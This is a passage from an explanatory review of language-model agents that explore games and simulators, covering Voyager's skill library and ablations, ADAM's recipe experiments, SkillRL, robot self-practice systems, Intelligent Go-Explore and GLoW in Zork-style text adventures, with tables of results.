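Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager and counted the items it discovered. With tasks in random order, it found 93% fewer items, which would be four or five instead of 63. Random order is a weak baseline because most Minecraft tasks have prerequisites. A curriculum that people wrote using expert knowledge of the game is a more informative comparison, and it also did worse than GPT-4's. It couldn't respond to the agent's situation, whereas GPT-4 could suggest collecting sand and cactus if the agent was in a desert.

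Removing the critic cut discoveries by 73%, the largest loss from removing any of the three kinds of feedback. The critic's answer determines whether the scaffold retries a task or moves on, and whether it stores a program. GPT-4 supplies this judgment, but it only has an effect because the scaffold prompts for it at the right moment and acts on the answer, so the 73% drop can't be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone.

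Voyager found 5.7 times as many unique items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, with the rest of the system unchanged. Good proposals are of little use if the model can't write programs that carry them out. Without the skill library, discoveries levelled off in the later stages, when tasks depend more on earlier ones.

These losses add up to far more than 100% because the components depend on each other, so a 93% loss doesn't mean that the curriculum contributed 93% of the performance.

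### Giving the library to another agent

Another experiment tested whether the library was useful outside Voyager. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, placed it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen before. For both Voyager and AutoGPT, GPT-4 first split each task into subgoals. Each version had three attempts per task, with a limit of 50 iterations.

| Successful attempts | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Total |
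|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 4/12 |
| Voyager without its library | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 11/12 |
| Voyager | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 12/12 |

AutoGPT succeeded only when it had Voyager's library. GPT-4 had written the programs in that library, but AutoGPT, which also used GPT-4, did not produce equivalents within 50 iterations. The library added a record of which code had worked. GPT-4 drafted the programs from its weights, running them in the game exposed errors, and the critic approved the final versions. The resulting knowledge is stored outside the model's weights, in files that a person can read, copy or delete.

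The evidence for this is thin, however. AutoGPT succeeded in four of its 24 attempts, all with the library. If the library made no difference, all four successes would still fall among the attempts with the library about 5% of the time by chance.

For Voyager itself, the library mostly saved time. With it, Voyager had one more success, and its successful attempts averaged 18 to 21 iterations, depending on the task, instead of 26 to 36. GPT-4 could usually work out the programs again without the library.

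AutoGPT also did much worse with the skill library than Voyager did without it. GPT-4 planned the subgoals for both agents, so the most obvious remaining difference is that AutoGPT lacked the critic. On these four tasks, checking each attempt may have mattered more than having the library.

Results from a later benchmark are more favorable to stored skills. In the Minecraft tasks of *Orak* (2025), agents had 100 steps to craft each item. An agent that saved and retrieved successful code scored 71.0, compared with 50.0 for an agent that relied on reflection and planning. Three newer models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each crafted all but the two hardest of the eight items.

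### Was GPT-4 recalling Minecraft guides?

People have written a great deal about Minecraft, and GPT-4 may have reproduced the order of tools from its training data. If so, Voyager's curriculum is closer to following a guide than to exploring. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the curriculum drew on what GPT-4 had learned from the internet, and they considered the wiki optional because even GPT-3.5 had good knowledge of the game.

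Some of Voyager's mistakes look like errors of recall. GPT-4 occasionally proposed crafting a "copper sword", which did not exist in the game at the time. Minecraft had copper and swords made of other metals, so the model was probably extending a familiar pattern. It also tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn. GPT-4 could correct such errors with feedback. When it tried to craft an "acacia axe", it received an error message that no such item existed and switched to a wooden axe.

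*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) measured how accurately Codex, the model that suggested ELLM's goals, produced Minecraft recipes. Codex gave the right ingredients for 66% of all items and 81% of those in the tool hierarchy. When the quantities also had to be right, the figures fell to 55% and 69%. GPT-4 may well be more accurate, but an agent that relied on recipes with this many errors would still need feedback from the game.

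Yu and Lu ran a more direct test by altering the crafting recipes so that the guides were wrong. They compared Voyager with their own agent, ADAM, both running on GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the average number of steps in successful runs, out of three runs of up to 200 steps each.

| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, normal recipes | 8 (3/3) | 10 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 113 (2/3) |
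| Voyager, altered recipes | 95 (2/3) | 152 (2/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) |
| ADAM, normal recipes | 23 (3/3) | 33 (3/3) | 53 (3/3) | 68 (3/3) |
| ADAM, altered recipes | 28 (3/3) | 52 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 109 (2/3) |

With altered recipes, Voyager needed about twelve times as many steps to make a wooden tool, and it never made an iron one. This suggests that much of its speed came from knowing the recipes in advance. But the test may have been harsher than intended, because Yu and Lu kept the interface's usual messages about missing ingredients even though these might not match the new recipes. Voyager may therefore have received false information from the game as well as from its memory.

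ADAM did better because its scaffold runs experiments. It replaces the names of actions with letters, so the model can't guess what they do. The scaffold performs an action several times and records which items appear and disappear. GPT-4 Turbo then proposes which items the action requires, and the scaffold tests the proposal by removing one item at a time. For example, if the agent can still make planks without a crafting table, the scaffold deletes the table from the list of requirements.

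This procedure identified the requirements in all 35 trials with GPT-4 Turbo, under both normal and altered recipes. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Yu and Lu had trained on Minecraft recipes succeeded in 5 of 35 trials under the normal recipes and in none under the altered ones. Training on the recipes was therefore not enough, but a capable model could infer new ones when the scaffold gave it clean evidence.

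ADAM had two advantages over Voyager. It could start its experiments with any item it had already discovered, and it chose from 41 ready-made actions instead of writing code. The comparison supports the objection that Voyager relied on recall, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can't explore under unfamiliar rules. Later agents have written skills for games that no guide describes, which is a better test of that ability.

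### Odyssey's hand-written library

*Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts its agent with 40 basic skills and 183 more complex ones built from them, whereas Voyager has to discover its skills. Odyssey's prompt for free exploration repeats, almost word for word, Voyager's goal of discovering diverse things.

Many of Odyssey's skills obtain their own prerequisites. If the agent calls mineDiamond without an iron pickaxe, the program calls craftIronPickaxe, which obtains whatever it needs. The model doesn't have to plan the order of the tech tree because the code already contains it. In 120 trials, the library obtained a diamond within ten minutes 92.5% of the time and always within fifteen.

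A small model can run the agent because the scaffold contains so much knowledge. Liu and colleagues used versions of Meta's Llama 3, including one with 8 billion parameters. This model was largely unable to write code that ran until it was given the library, after which the agent explored better than Voyager did with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini. The team did not run Voyager with GPT-4 because they estimated it would cost thousands of dollars per experiment.

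Even with a skill library, the agent did better when its model had learned more about Minecraft. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on more than 390,000 questions and answers generated from the Minecraft wiki, then compared it with the original model using the same library. The thirteen tasks included fighting monsters, cooking and raising animals. For the fights, code could supply the steps for making a sword, but the model had to plan which weapons and armour were worth the time to make. Across all thirteen tasks, the original model succeeded in 43 of 104 attempts and the trained one in 72.

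### SkillRL: training the model to use its library

Research on skill libraries has grown quickly since Voyager. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers from 2023 to May 2026, 103 of them from 2026. The word "skill" now covers at least six kinds of object, including code, written advice and small sets of additional weights.

The skills in *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are written advice. Each has a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. For example, an agent that has to collect two objects should secure the first before searching for the second. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, writes the skills after analysing successful and failed attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model that acts.

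Unlike Voyager, SkillRL also updates the acting model's weights. Qwen first learns from examples in which o3 demonstrates how to use skills. It then trains with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At intervals, the scaffold identifies the types of task the agent still often fails, and o3 writes new skills for them. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training.

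The table shows success rates in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| SkillRL, no new skills during training | 84.4% | 70.3% |
| SkillRL, raw records of attempts instead of skills | 61.7% | 50.2% |
| SkillRL, no worked examples before GRPO | 65.2% | 46.5% |

SkillRL scores 12.3 points higher than GRPO in ALFWorld, and Xia and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the skills. Some of the gain may instead come from imitating a stronger model, because SkillRL's model also learned from o3's worked examples, which plain GRPO does not include.

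The methods in the bottom two rows scored below plain GRPO, so adding stored experience can make an agent worse. Raw records of past attempts are long and full of irrelevant steps. Even well-written skills did not help until Qwen had been trained to use them. GPT-4 could use Voyager's library without such training, but it is a much larger model. How much a library helps therefore depends partly on the model's weights.

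### Robots that set their own practice tasks

By 2026, several groups had applied Voyager's approach to robots. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a team of language-model agents called RATs practise in a simulator before receiving any tasks. The agents propose something to try, write code for the robot arm, check each step and store functions that work. They keep a separate list of lessons from failures.

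The model proposes a set of candidate tasks, but a hand-written formula makes the choice:

score = novelty × learnability

For a task that combines one object with one skill, novelty is 1/√(n + 1), where n is how often the agent has tried that combination. This has the same form as the weight with which Go-Explore selects cells. Learnability is 4r(1 − r), where r is a cautious estimate of the success rate of the required skills. It equals 1 when r is 0.5 and falls to 0 for tasks that the agent always completes or always fails. With three invented candidates, the calculation looks like this:

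| Candidate | Earlier tries n | Success rate r | Novelty | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Lift the mug | 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Balance the spoon | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The robot practises lifting the mug because it would almost certainly fail at balancing the spoon, even though that task is newer. OMNI used the model to judge which tasks were interesting and a statistic to measure progress. Here, the model determines which tasks are on the list, and arithmetic selects the one to practise.

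After practice, RATs succeeded in 43.8% of trials on LIBERO-PRO, a set of tasks that differ from the standard versions in layout or content. CaP-Agent0, a single agent that writes robot code without prior practice, succeeded in 23.2%. On MolmoSpaces, another simulated benchmark, RATs succeeded in 38.0% of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 21.0%. These differences combine the effects of practice and a more elaborate team of agents.

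Zhang and colleagues tested the library separately, much as Wang and colleagues had done, by giving it to the other agent, CaP-Agent0. Skills from LIBERO-PRO improved CaP-Agent0 by 8.9 points in a simulator where RATs had never practised, and skills from play added 8.8 points in tests on real robots. The library is therefore useful without the rest of the system, but these gains are about half those of the full system, which were measured on different tasks.

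In a second robot system, described in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), agents build practice tasks from recorded data and revise a shared skill library and a system prompt, starting from 15 tools and skills. Although the model's weights and the harness stay fixed during practice, success on 22 tasks rose from 28.6% in the first round to 95.0% in the fifteenth, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). One of the large gains followed a change to the prompt alone, so written instructions can matter as well as stored code.

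### When a library stores mistakes

Adding skills to a library can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues describe a robot system called ASPIRE, whose success rate on ten long tasks rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with one built from 90 other tasks. But on one of the ten, turning on a stove and placing a moka pot, it succeeded 68% of the time with skills from 50 tasks and 26% with skills from all 90. Li found similar results elsewhere, where retrieval sometimes got worse as libraries grew.

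Many systems therefore test a skill before storing it. In Skill2Real, another robot system that Li and colleagues cover, a new or revised skill has to pass a test of 25 trials from fresh starting positions. Without this requirement, success on long tasks fell from 56.3% to 43.0%. Much of the library's value depends on this check, as it does on the critic in Voyager.

That check is hardest to provide when the agent explores without supervision. *SEAR* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, includes a setting in which the agent practises for two hours in each scene with no instruction and no judge. It learns the task only afterwards and has one chance to rewrite its code. Li and colleagues describe one run in which the agent had to build its own test of success and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. Of the 699 later attempts that passed the test, 91% had actually failed, but the agent saved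 the test's results as facts. The run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

A skill library can also keep changing without improving the agent. Li and colleagues cite a report on an agent that spent 123 rounds developing skills for a simulated kitchen. It proposed 847 changes to its skills and accepted 57, but never completed the target task in 486 attempts. During the same period, people made 113 repairs to the harness.

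## Intelligent Go-Explore puts a model at every decision, 2024–2025

Voyager can reuse a program, but it can't return to an earlier point in the game. Go-Explore can, but people had to write its rules for where to return, what to do there and what to keep in its archive. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu and colleagues kept the archive and the return step but had a language model make all three decisions. They posted the first version of the paper in May 2024 and the last in February 2025, and their results come from models released in 2024.

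### The loop

The scaffold runs the same cycle as Go-Explore, but the model makes the choices:

1. It lists the archived states with index numbers, and the model answers with the number of the most promising one. The scaffold restores the environment to exactly that state.
2. It gives the model the current state and a list of the actions already tried there. The model picks the next action, the scaffold carries it out and adds it to the list, and this repeats for a fixed number of actions.
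3. For each new state, the model answers whether it is "interestingly new". The prompt explains this as a novel state that is relevant to the task or could lead to further discoveries. The scaffold archives the states that pass.
4. The scaffold starts again from the first step until it has used up its budget of returns, then outputs the best sequence of actions it has found.

Earlier prompts and answers stay in the model's input, so the model's stated reason for choosing a state can influence the actions it picks there. In the harder environments, the model also writes out its reasoning before each choice. If an answer is unusable, which happened less than 0.1% of the time, the scaffold chooses at random.

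For text adventures, Lu and colleagues reversed the third step. The scaffold adds every new state to the archive, and the model then removes states that are no longer relevant, that it has fully explored, or that resemble another state with more progress. The model can therefore discard a discovery that was useful earlier, whereas in the standard version an archived state stays permanently.

### One puzzle, move by move

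In the Game of 24, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides four numbers to make 24, using each number exactly once. A state is the list of numbers left, and an action merges two of them into one. The run below is invented, but it starts from 2, 8, 8 and 14, one of the paper's example states.

| Operation | Starting from | Move | Numbers left | Archived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 8, 8, 14 | 14 + 2 = 16 | 8, 8, 16 | yes |
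| 2 | 8, 8, 16 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 8, 24 | no |
| 3 | 8, 24 | 24 − 8 = 16 | 16 | no |
| 4 | 2, 8, 8, 14 (return) | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 4, 8, 14 | yes |
| 5 | 4, 8, 14 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 4, 6 | yes |
| 6 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | solved |

The second move reaches 24 too early, with an 8 still unused. The model can now return to either of two archived states, the original numbers or 8, 8 and 16. The second set can't make 24, so returning to it would waste two more operations. If the model returns to the original numbers, the prompt lists 14 + 2 as already tried, and the model picks a different operation. At the fifth move, knowing that 4 × 6 = 24 helps. Lu and colleagues think this kind of familiarity with numbers explains the method's success on these puzzles.

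The model doesn't have to calculate, because the scaffold gives it a list of legal moves with their results. In Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that reached 74% on the same game, the model had to do the arithmetic itself, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The game is small enough to search completely. Lu and colleagues count at most 24 first moves, 12 second moves and 4 last moves, or 1,152 sequences, so depth-first search, which follows each line of moves to its end before backing up, will eventually find a solution. With GPT-4, Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test puzzles within 150 operations and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search.

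### What the program still supplies

The model makes all the judgments about states and actions, but the scaffold keeps the memory, and people wrote the goal and advice into the prompt. In a cooking game, for example, the prompt warns that preparing an ingredient the wrong way loses the game.

The exact resets, which the original Go-Explore also used, matter at least as much. They require a simulator, and all the experiments used deterministic environments. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model could instead retrace its steps from a written record, but did not test this. The archive also contains only states the agent has reached, so the model can't return to an invented one.

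The scaffold also sets the timing. The model can't cut short a burst of actions that is going badly or extend one that is going well. Lu and colleagues fixed the length of each burst according to how many steps it usually takes to make reasonable progress in that environment, which is itself knowledge about the task:

| | Returns to the archive | Actions per return | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|
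| Game of 24 | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| BabyAI | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Treasure Hunter | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Cooking Game | 48 | 5 | 240 |
| Coin Collector | 125 | 1 | 125 |

In *LLM-First Search* (2025), a later method, the model first decides at each step whether to continue on the current path or explore an alternative. It also estimates the value of each available action, and the scaffold puts the actions not taken into a queue sorted by those values. If the model decides to explore, the scaffold takes the action at the front of the queue. In Intelligent Go-Explore, by contrast, the program controls when to switch paths and the model chooses where to go.

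### Tests in a grid world and in text adventures

Lu and colleagues compared the method with three other ways of using the same model, GPT-4, each with the same number of environment steps. The simplest gives the model the history so far and asks for the next action. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, were also baselines in the Voyager experiments. ReAct has the model reason in writing before it acts, and Reflexion also carries written lessons into each new attempt.

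In BabyAI, the grid world from OMNI's tests, the agent sees only the part of an 8-by-8 grid in front of it. It receives instructions of increasing difficulty, up to "put next to", which requires finding one object and dropping it beside another. The other games come from TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. In Treasure Hunter, the agent searches 20 rooms for an object and may need keys. In the Cooking Game, it has to find a recipe and up to five ingredients in 13 rooms, then cut and cook the ingredients as instructed. In Coin Collector, it only has to find a coin in a maze of 40 rooms, but the shortest route takes 20 steps and the game ends after 25.

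The table shows success rates in percent, over 100 puzzles for the Game of 24 and 25 runs for each of the other tasks.

| | GPT-4 alone | ReAct | Reflexion | Intelligent Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70 | 82 | 83 | 100 |
| BabyAI "put next to", text | 12 | 48 | not tested | 84 |
| BabyAI "put next to", images | 8 | 8 | not tested | 52 |
| Treasure Hunter | 64 | 84 | 80 | 96 |
| Cooking Game | 40 | 56 | 52 | 92 |
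| Coin Collector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

ReAct did about as well as Intelligent Go-Explore on easier instructions in the text version of BabyAI, but fell behind on "put next to". GLAM, a language model trained in BabyAI for 1.5 million steps, succeeded on that instruction only 4% of the time.

Coin Collector has the most striking result, but it provides the least evidence about the model's judgment. An agent without an archive has five spare steps, so it can make only about two wrong turns into dead ends before time runs out. Intelligent Go-Explore can try one corridor, jump back and try another. Lu and colleagues observed that it chose rooms with unexplored exits and removed exhausted ones, much like breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away, then every room two steps away. Exploring one action at a time makes this pattern easy to follow. An ordinary breadth-first program with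 the same resets might also have found the coin, but the paper doesn't compare against one in this game.

When BabyAI supplied images instead of text, GPT-4o sometimes did worse than random actions. On "pick up" tasks, random actions succeeded 42% of the time, GPT-4o alone 24% and ReAct 12%. Intelligent Go-Explore reached 60% with the same model. The archive probably helped because the agent could save a position it had reached by luck and leave a bad one, whereas ReAct had to continue from its mistakes until the attempt ended.

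### Replacing the model's choices one at a time

Lu and colleagues also ran ablations on three of the tasks, in which they replaced the model's choice of action or state with a uniformly random one, replaced its filtering with a rule that archives everything, or deleted the list of actions already tried. They tested a version of the original Go-Explore too, which favours rarely visited states and acts at random. The table shows success rates in percent.

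| | Game of 24 | BabyAI "put next to" | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| No archive filtering | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three removed | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No list of tried actions | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Original Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

The margins of error are up to 20 points in BabyAI and the Cooking Game. In the Cooking Game, the agent succeeded 19 times out of 25 when states were chosen at random, compared with 23 otherwise, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The losses from random actions are far too large to be explained by chance.

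Random actions hurt performance more when a solution needs more correct moves in a row. In the Game of 24, any three legal moves make a complete attempt, and the program can make 50 attempts, so random play often finds an answer. One successful run in the Cooking Game took 44 turns, and the agent had to grill the carrot on the barbecue and fry the cheese on the stove. Frying an ingredient that should be grilled loses the game. Random commands rarely make any partial progress for the archive to preserve.

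Choosing the right state matters most in BabyAI. A burst of ten actions covers only a small part of the task, so it helps to return to a state where the agent already holds the object. In the Game of 24, a burst that starts from the original four numbers is long enough to finish the puzzle, so a poor choice does little harm. The Cooking Game is also a long task, but its archive held only about four states on average after the model filtered it. A random pick from four good states is often a good one, which may be why random selection hurt less there than in BabyAI. Choosing states and filtering the archive can partly substitute for each other, so the losses from removing the model from each decision can't simply be added.

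Filtering reduced the average archive from 203.5 states to 25.5 in BabyAI and from 22.4 to 4.4 in the Cooking Game. It made little difference in the Game of 24 (18.5 against 15.6). The scaffold puts the whole archive in the prompt, so filtering also shortens the model's input. Lu and colleagues suggest input length as one reason Reflexion did no better than ReAct in text adventures, since its record of a long earlier attempt may have been too much for the model to use.

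The most surprising result came from removing the list of tried actions, which is simple bookkeeping. Without it, success in the Game of 24 fell to 33%, well below the 61% of the version in which the model made no choices at all. A model that prefers a certain first move will tend to pick it again whenever it sees the same numbers, whereas random choice covers more of the possibilities. The effect is strongest in this game because the search keeps returning to the same few states. BabyAI and the Cooking Game have many more states, and the agent returns to each one less often. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) reports the same habit in small grids with hidden rewards, where models kept revisiting states they already knew.

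These ablations compare the model's choices with random ones rather than with well-designed rules. Lu and colleagues used random replacements because writing sensible rules for text descriptions would have taken a great deal of time. The version of the original Go-Explore they tested was also given no information about keys, doors or recipes, although Go-Explore had done much better on Montezuma's Revenge when people gave it such information. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can save people the work of writing rules, but not that it chooses better than an expert's rules would.

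### Other models and plainer prompts

Lu and colleagues repeated the Game of 24 using the same scaffold with two other models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3 400B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

| Success rate | Model alone | ReAct | Reflexion | Intelligent Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70% | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama-3 400B | 44% | 68% | 54% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24% | 58% | 80% | 86% |

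The models differ by 46 points when they play alone and by 14 with the full scaffold. But for Claude, Reflexion came within 6 points of the full scaffold, a gap that is not statistically significant. These results don't show that the scaffold makes the choice of model unimportant, because even random choices succeeded 61% of the time on this task. With the full scaffold, GPT-3.5 reached 57% in the Game of 24 but failed every run of "put next to" and the Cooking Game. GPT-4 did far better on those two tasks with ReAct, a much simpler program.

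Another test measured how much the method depended on advice in the prompt. The researchers removed the worked examples from the Game of 24 prompt, a reminder in BabyAI not to repeat actions that have no effect, and some tips about ingredients and furniture in the Cooking Game.

| Success rate, original prompt → plain prompt | Model alone | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% → 35% | 82% → 71% | 100% → 96% |
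| BabyAI "put next to" | 12% → 8% | 48% → 24% | 84% → 68% |
| Cooking Game | 40% → 44% | 56% → 48% | 92% → 72% |

Intelligent Go-Explore stayed ahead of the other methods in every case. Lu and colleagues describe its losses as modest compared with those of the other methods, but in the Cooking Game it lost 20 points while ReAct lost 8. In BabyAI, deleting one reminder may have lowered its score by 16 points. The plain prompts still contained the goal, the rules and the list of commands, so the test shows that the agent can work without hints but not whether it can work without a description of its world.

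Each task cost between one and two dollars in model calls.

### A retest in harder text adventures

The games in Lu and colleagues' paper are short and have generated maps. Jericho is a collection of text adventures that people wrote for human players, with larger worlds and puzzles that can require objects from many rooms away. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) describes Deephome as a game about restoring an abandoned mountain kingdom so that its inhabitants can return, and Zork I as one about collecting treasures from an underground empire and bringing them back to a trophy case. Zork I accepts commands of up to five words from a vocabulary of 697, which allows about 160 trillion possible inputs at each turn, almost all of them nonsense.

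In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) re-implemented Intelligent Go-Explore for ten of these games as a baseline for their own method, GLoW. All the language-model agents used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and each had 1,000 steps per run. The table shows the highest score from each run, averaged over three runs.

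| | ReAct | Reflexion | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deephome | 11.0 | 22.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| Detective | 113.3 | 166.7 | 316.7 | 310.0 |
| Temple | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 21.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 |
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Zork III | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Balances | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
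| Ztuu | 18.7 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| Zork I | 48.3 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 73.0 |

Intelligent Go-Explore scored higher than ReAct in six games, tied in two and trailed in two. Its lead is clear in Deephome, Detective and Temple. Most of the other differences, including its 4-point deficit in Zork I, are small compared with the variation between runs.

Part of the lead in Deephome may have little to do with the model's judgment. ReAct restarted the game every 50 steps, so it could never get further than 50 steps in. Intelligent Go-Explore could begin its next 50 steps where an earlier burst had ended, so even a mediocre choice of state would let it go deeper than ReAct. The archive allowed the same in Zork I, but the three runs there ended within about a point of one another, which suggests that they all got stuck at the same obstacle.

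The retest also changed the method by using bursts of 50 actions for every agent, where Lu and colleagues had used one to ten. With 1,000 steps, this left only about 20 chances to choose a state, compared with 48 in the much smaller Cooking Game. Shorter bursts might have done better or worse. Kim and Hwang were testing a competing method, so they had no particular reason to tune this one.

The scaffold also gave every agent a list of the commands that the game would accept, though the model could write others. Earlier papers had reported scores near zero for language-model agents in Jericho. Here, even plain ReAct scored 48.3 in Zork I, higher than some agents trained by reinforcement learning for a million steps or more. Kim and Hwang credit the list of commands for the improvement, but the earlier papers also used different models.

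Reflexion, like ReAct, started over every 50 steps, and it did no better in Zork I with 20 attempts. It can do better with more attempts. In *APEX* (2026), which used 50 attempts per game and averaged the last five, Reflexion scored 59.8 in Zork I and an agent without memory scored 39.8. In Deephome, they scored 29.6 and 17.2. Lu and colleagues' finding that lessons from earlier attempts don't help therefore seems specific to their setup.

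### How GLoW gets more from the same model

Kim and Hwang kept the archive but also had the same small model write two kinds of analysis, one for choosing a state and one for acting from it.

To help the model choose a state, the scaffold stores every action and game response from the five attempts with the highest peak scores. The model reads these records and summarizes what the agent has reached, where attempts get stuck, what earns points and what to investigate next. It then picks the archived state that best fits the summary. In one Zork I run, the model wrote in its summary that entering the cellar had earned 25 points, that two of the attempts had ended with a troll killing or nearly killing the agent, and that there were unexplored passages beyond the troll.

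Kim and Hwang modelled this on UCB, a standard formula for balancing exploration against exploitation, which ranks options by

V + c√(ln N / n)

where V is the average reward from a state so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits and c sets the weight of exploration. With c = 10 and N = 100, a state visited 4 times gets a bonus of 10.7, and one visited 25 times gets 4.3. The bonus depends only on counts. In GLoW, the model estimates a state's potential from the reasons why attempts failed there. A cellar in which many attempts have died would get a small bonus from UCB, but GLoW can rate it highly if the troll seems to be guarding something.

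The other analysis guides the actions. From each chosen state, the agent makes three attempts of up to 50 steps. After each one, the model compares all the attempts from that state, together with the five best overall, and writes down which actions at which places made a difference. This imitates a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the reward that follows action a in state s, and V is the average reward from that state. Suppose three attempts earn 0, 5 and 25 points from the cellar onward, and only the last used the sword. The average is 10, so the advantage of using the sword is about 15. The model writes this as a sentence instead of a number, for example that hitting the troll with the sword kills it and clears the exits. The next attempt starts with that note in its prompt.

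Comparing attempts should also give a more reliable lesson than reflecting on a single one. If m attempts are independent and equally noisy, the variance of their average is 1/m of the variance of one. Kim and Hwang cite this as proof that their method reduces noise, but their attempts aren't independent, because each builds on notes from the one before. Even if they were independent, the reduction would be modest with three attempts per state.

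Their ablations remove the parts separately:

| Score | Zork I | Ludicorp | Deephome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLoW | 73.0 | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| Reflexion instead of comparing attempts | 70.0 | 54.7 | 56.7 |
| No written summary for choosing states | 62.0 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| No store of best attempts | 61.7 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| None of these | 51.3 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | 44.3 | 28.3 | 71.3 |

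The analysis for choosing states seems to matter more than the comparison of attempts in Zork I, and less in Ludicorp. These rankings are tentative because there were only three runs, with spreads of more than 20 points in some cells. The combined effect is clearer. With the same weights and number of steps, and at about the same cost of $4 to $6 per run, GLoW scored 29 points more than Intelligent Go-Explore in Zork I and 45 more in Ludicorp, but gained almost nothing in Deephome. GLoW's scores may be slightly inflated, because Kim and Hwang chose three attempts per state after trying one to five on six of the games in the comparison.

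Only the scaffold changed, so in that sense the improvement comes from it. But the scaffold contains no knowledge of trolls or swords. It collects the right evidence and has the model interpret it, and a model that couldn't do so would gain little.

GPT-4.1-mini had probably not memorised the maps. It gave the right route for only 10.9% of questions about Zork I and 17.0% of those about Deephome when asked for a route between two places without having played. The check covered only navigation, so the model may still have memorised solutions to some of the puzzles.

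### What counts as promising

Kim and Hwang's main criticism of Intelligent Go-Explore is that its criterion for selecting states is ill-defined. The selection prompt consists of the archive and the instruction to "Select the most promising state." Elsewhere in the prompt, Lu and colleagues explain "promising" as likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states. These aims can favor different states, such as a room next to the goal with nothing new in it and an unexplored wing far from anything useful, and the prompt has no instructions for weighing them.

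Anyone can calculate why the original Go-Explore selects one cell over another. With a language model, the trade-off depends on the model's weights, and a different model or a reworded prompt might change it without anyone noticing. Lu and colleagues raise a version of this problem with the example of a model biased against anything purple, which would never explore purple states. They saw no such bias in their games.

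They also have a reason for leaving the word open, since a fixed definition would miss discoveries its author didn't anticipate. The experiments are limited evidence for this, because every task had a stated goal and a human could have guessed which objects were important. But the experiments do show that a vague instruction can work. In BabyAI, the agent scored 36 points higher when GPT-4 chose the states than when they were chosen at random.

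GLoW is more specific about the evidence the model should consider, but it doesn't define "promising" either. A state's potential is still whatever the model estimates it to be, and the final choice still depends on a prompt. GLoW's advantage may lie mostly in the evidence, since a record of several attempts that ended in a cellar gives the model more to reason about than a description of the cellar, which gives little indication of what lies beyond it.

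Experience is especially valuable where common sense is misleading. In one room of Zork I, the noise is so loud that the obvious command, to take the platinum bar, fails unless the player types "echo" first. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned this from stored attempts. A model relying on its general sense of what looks promising would probably keep trying to take the bar.

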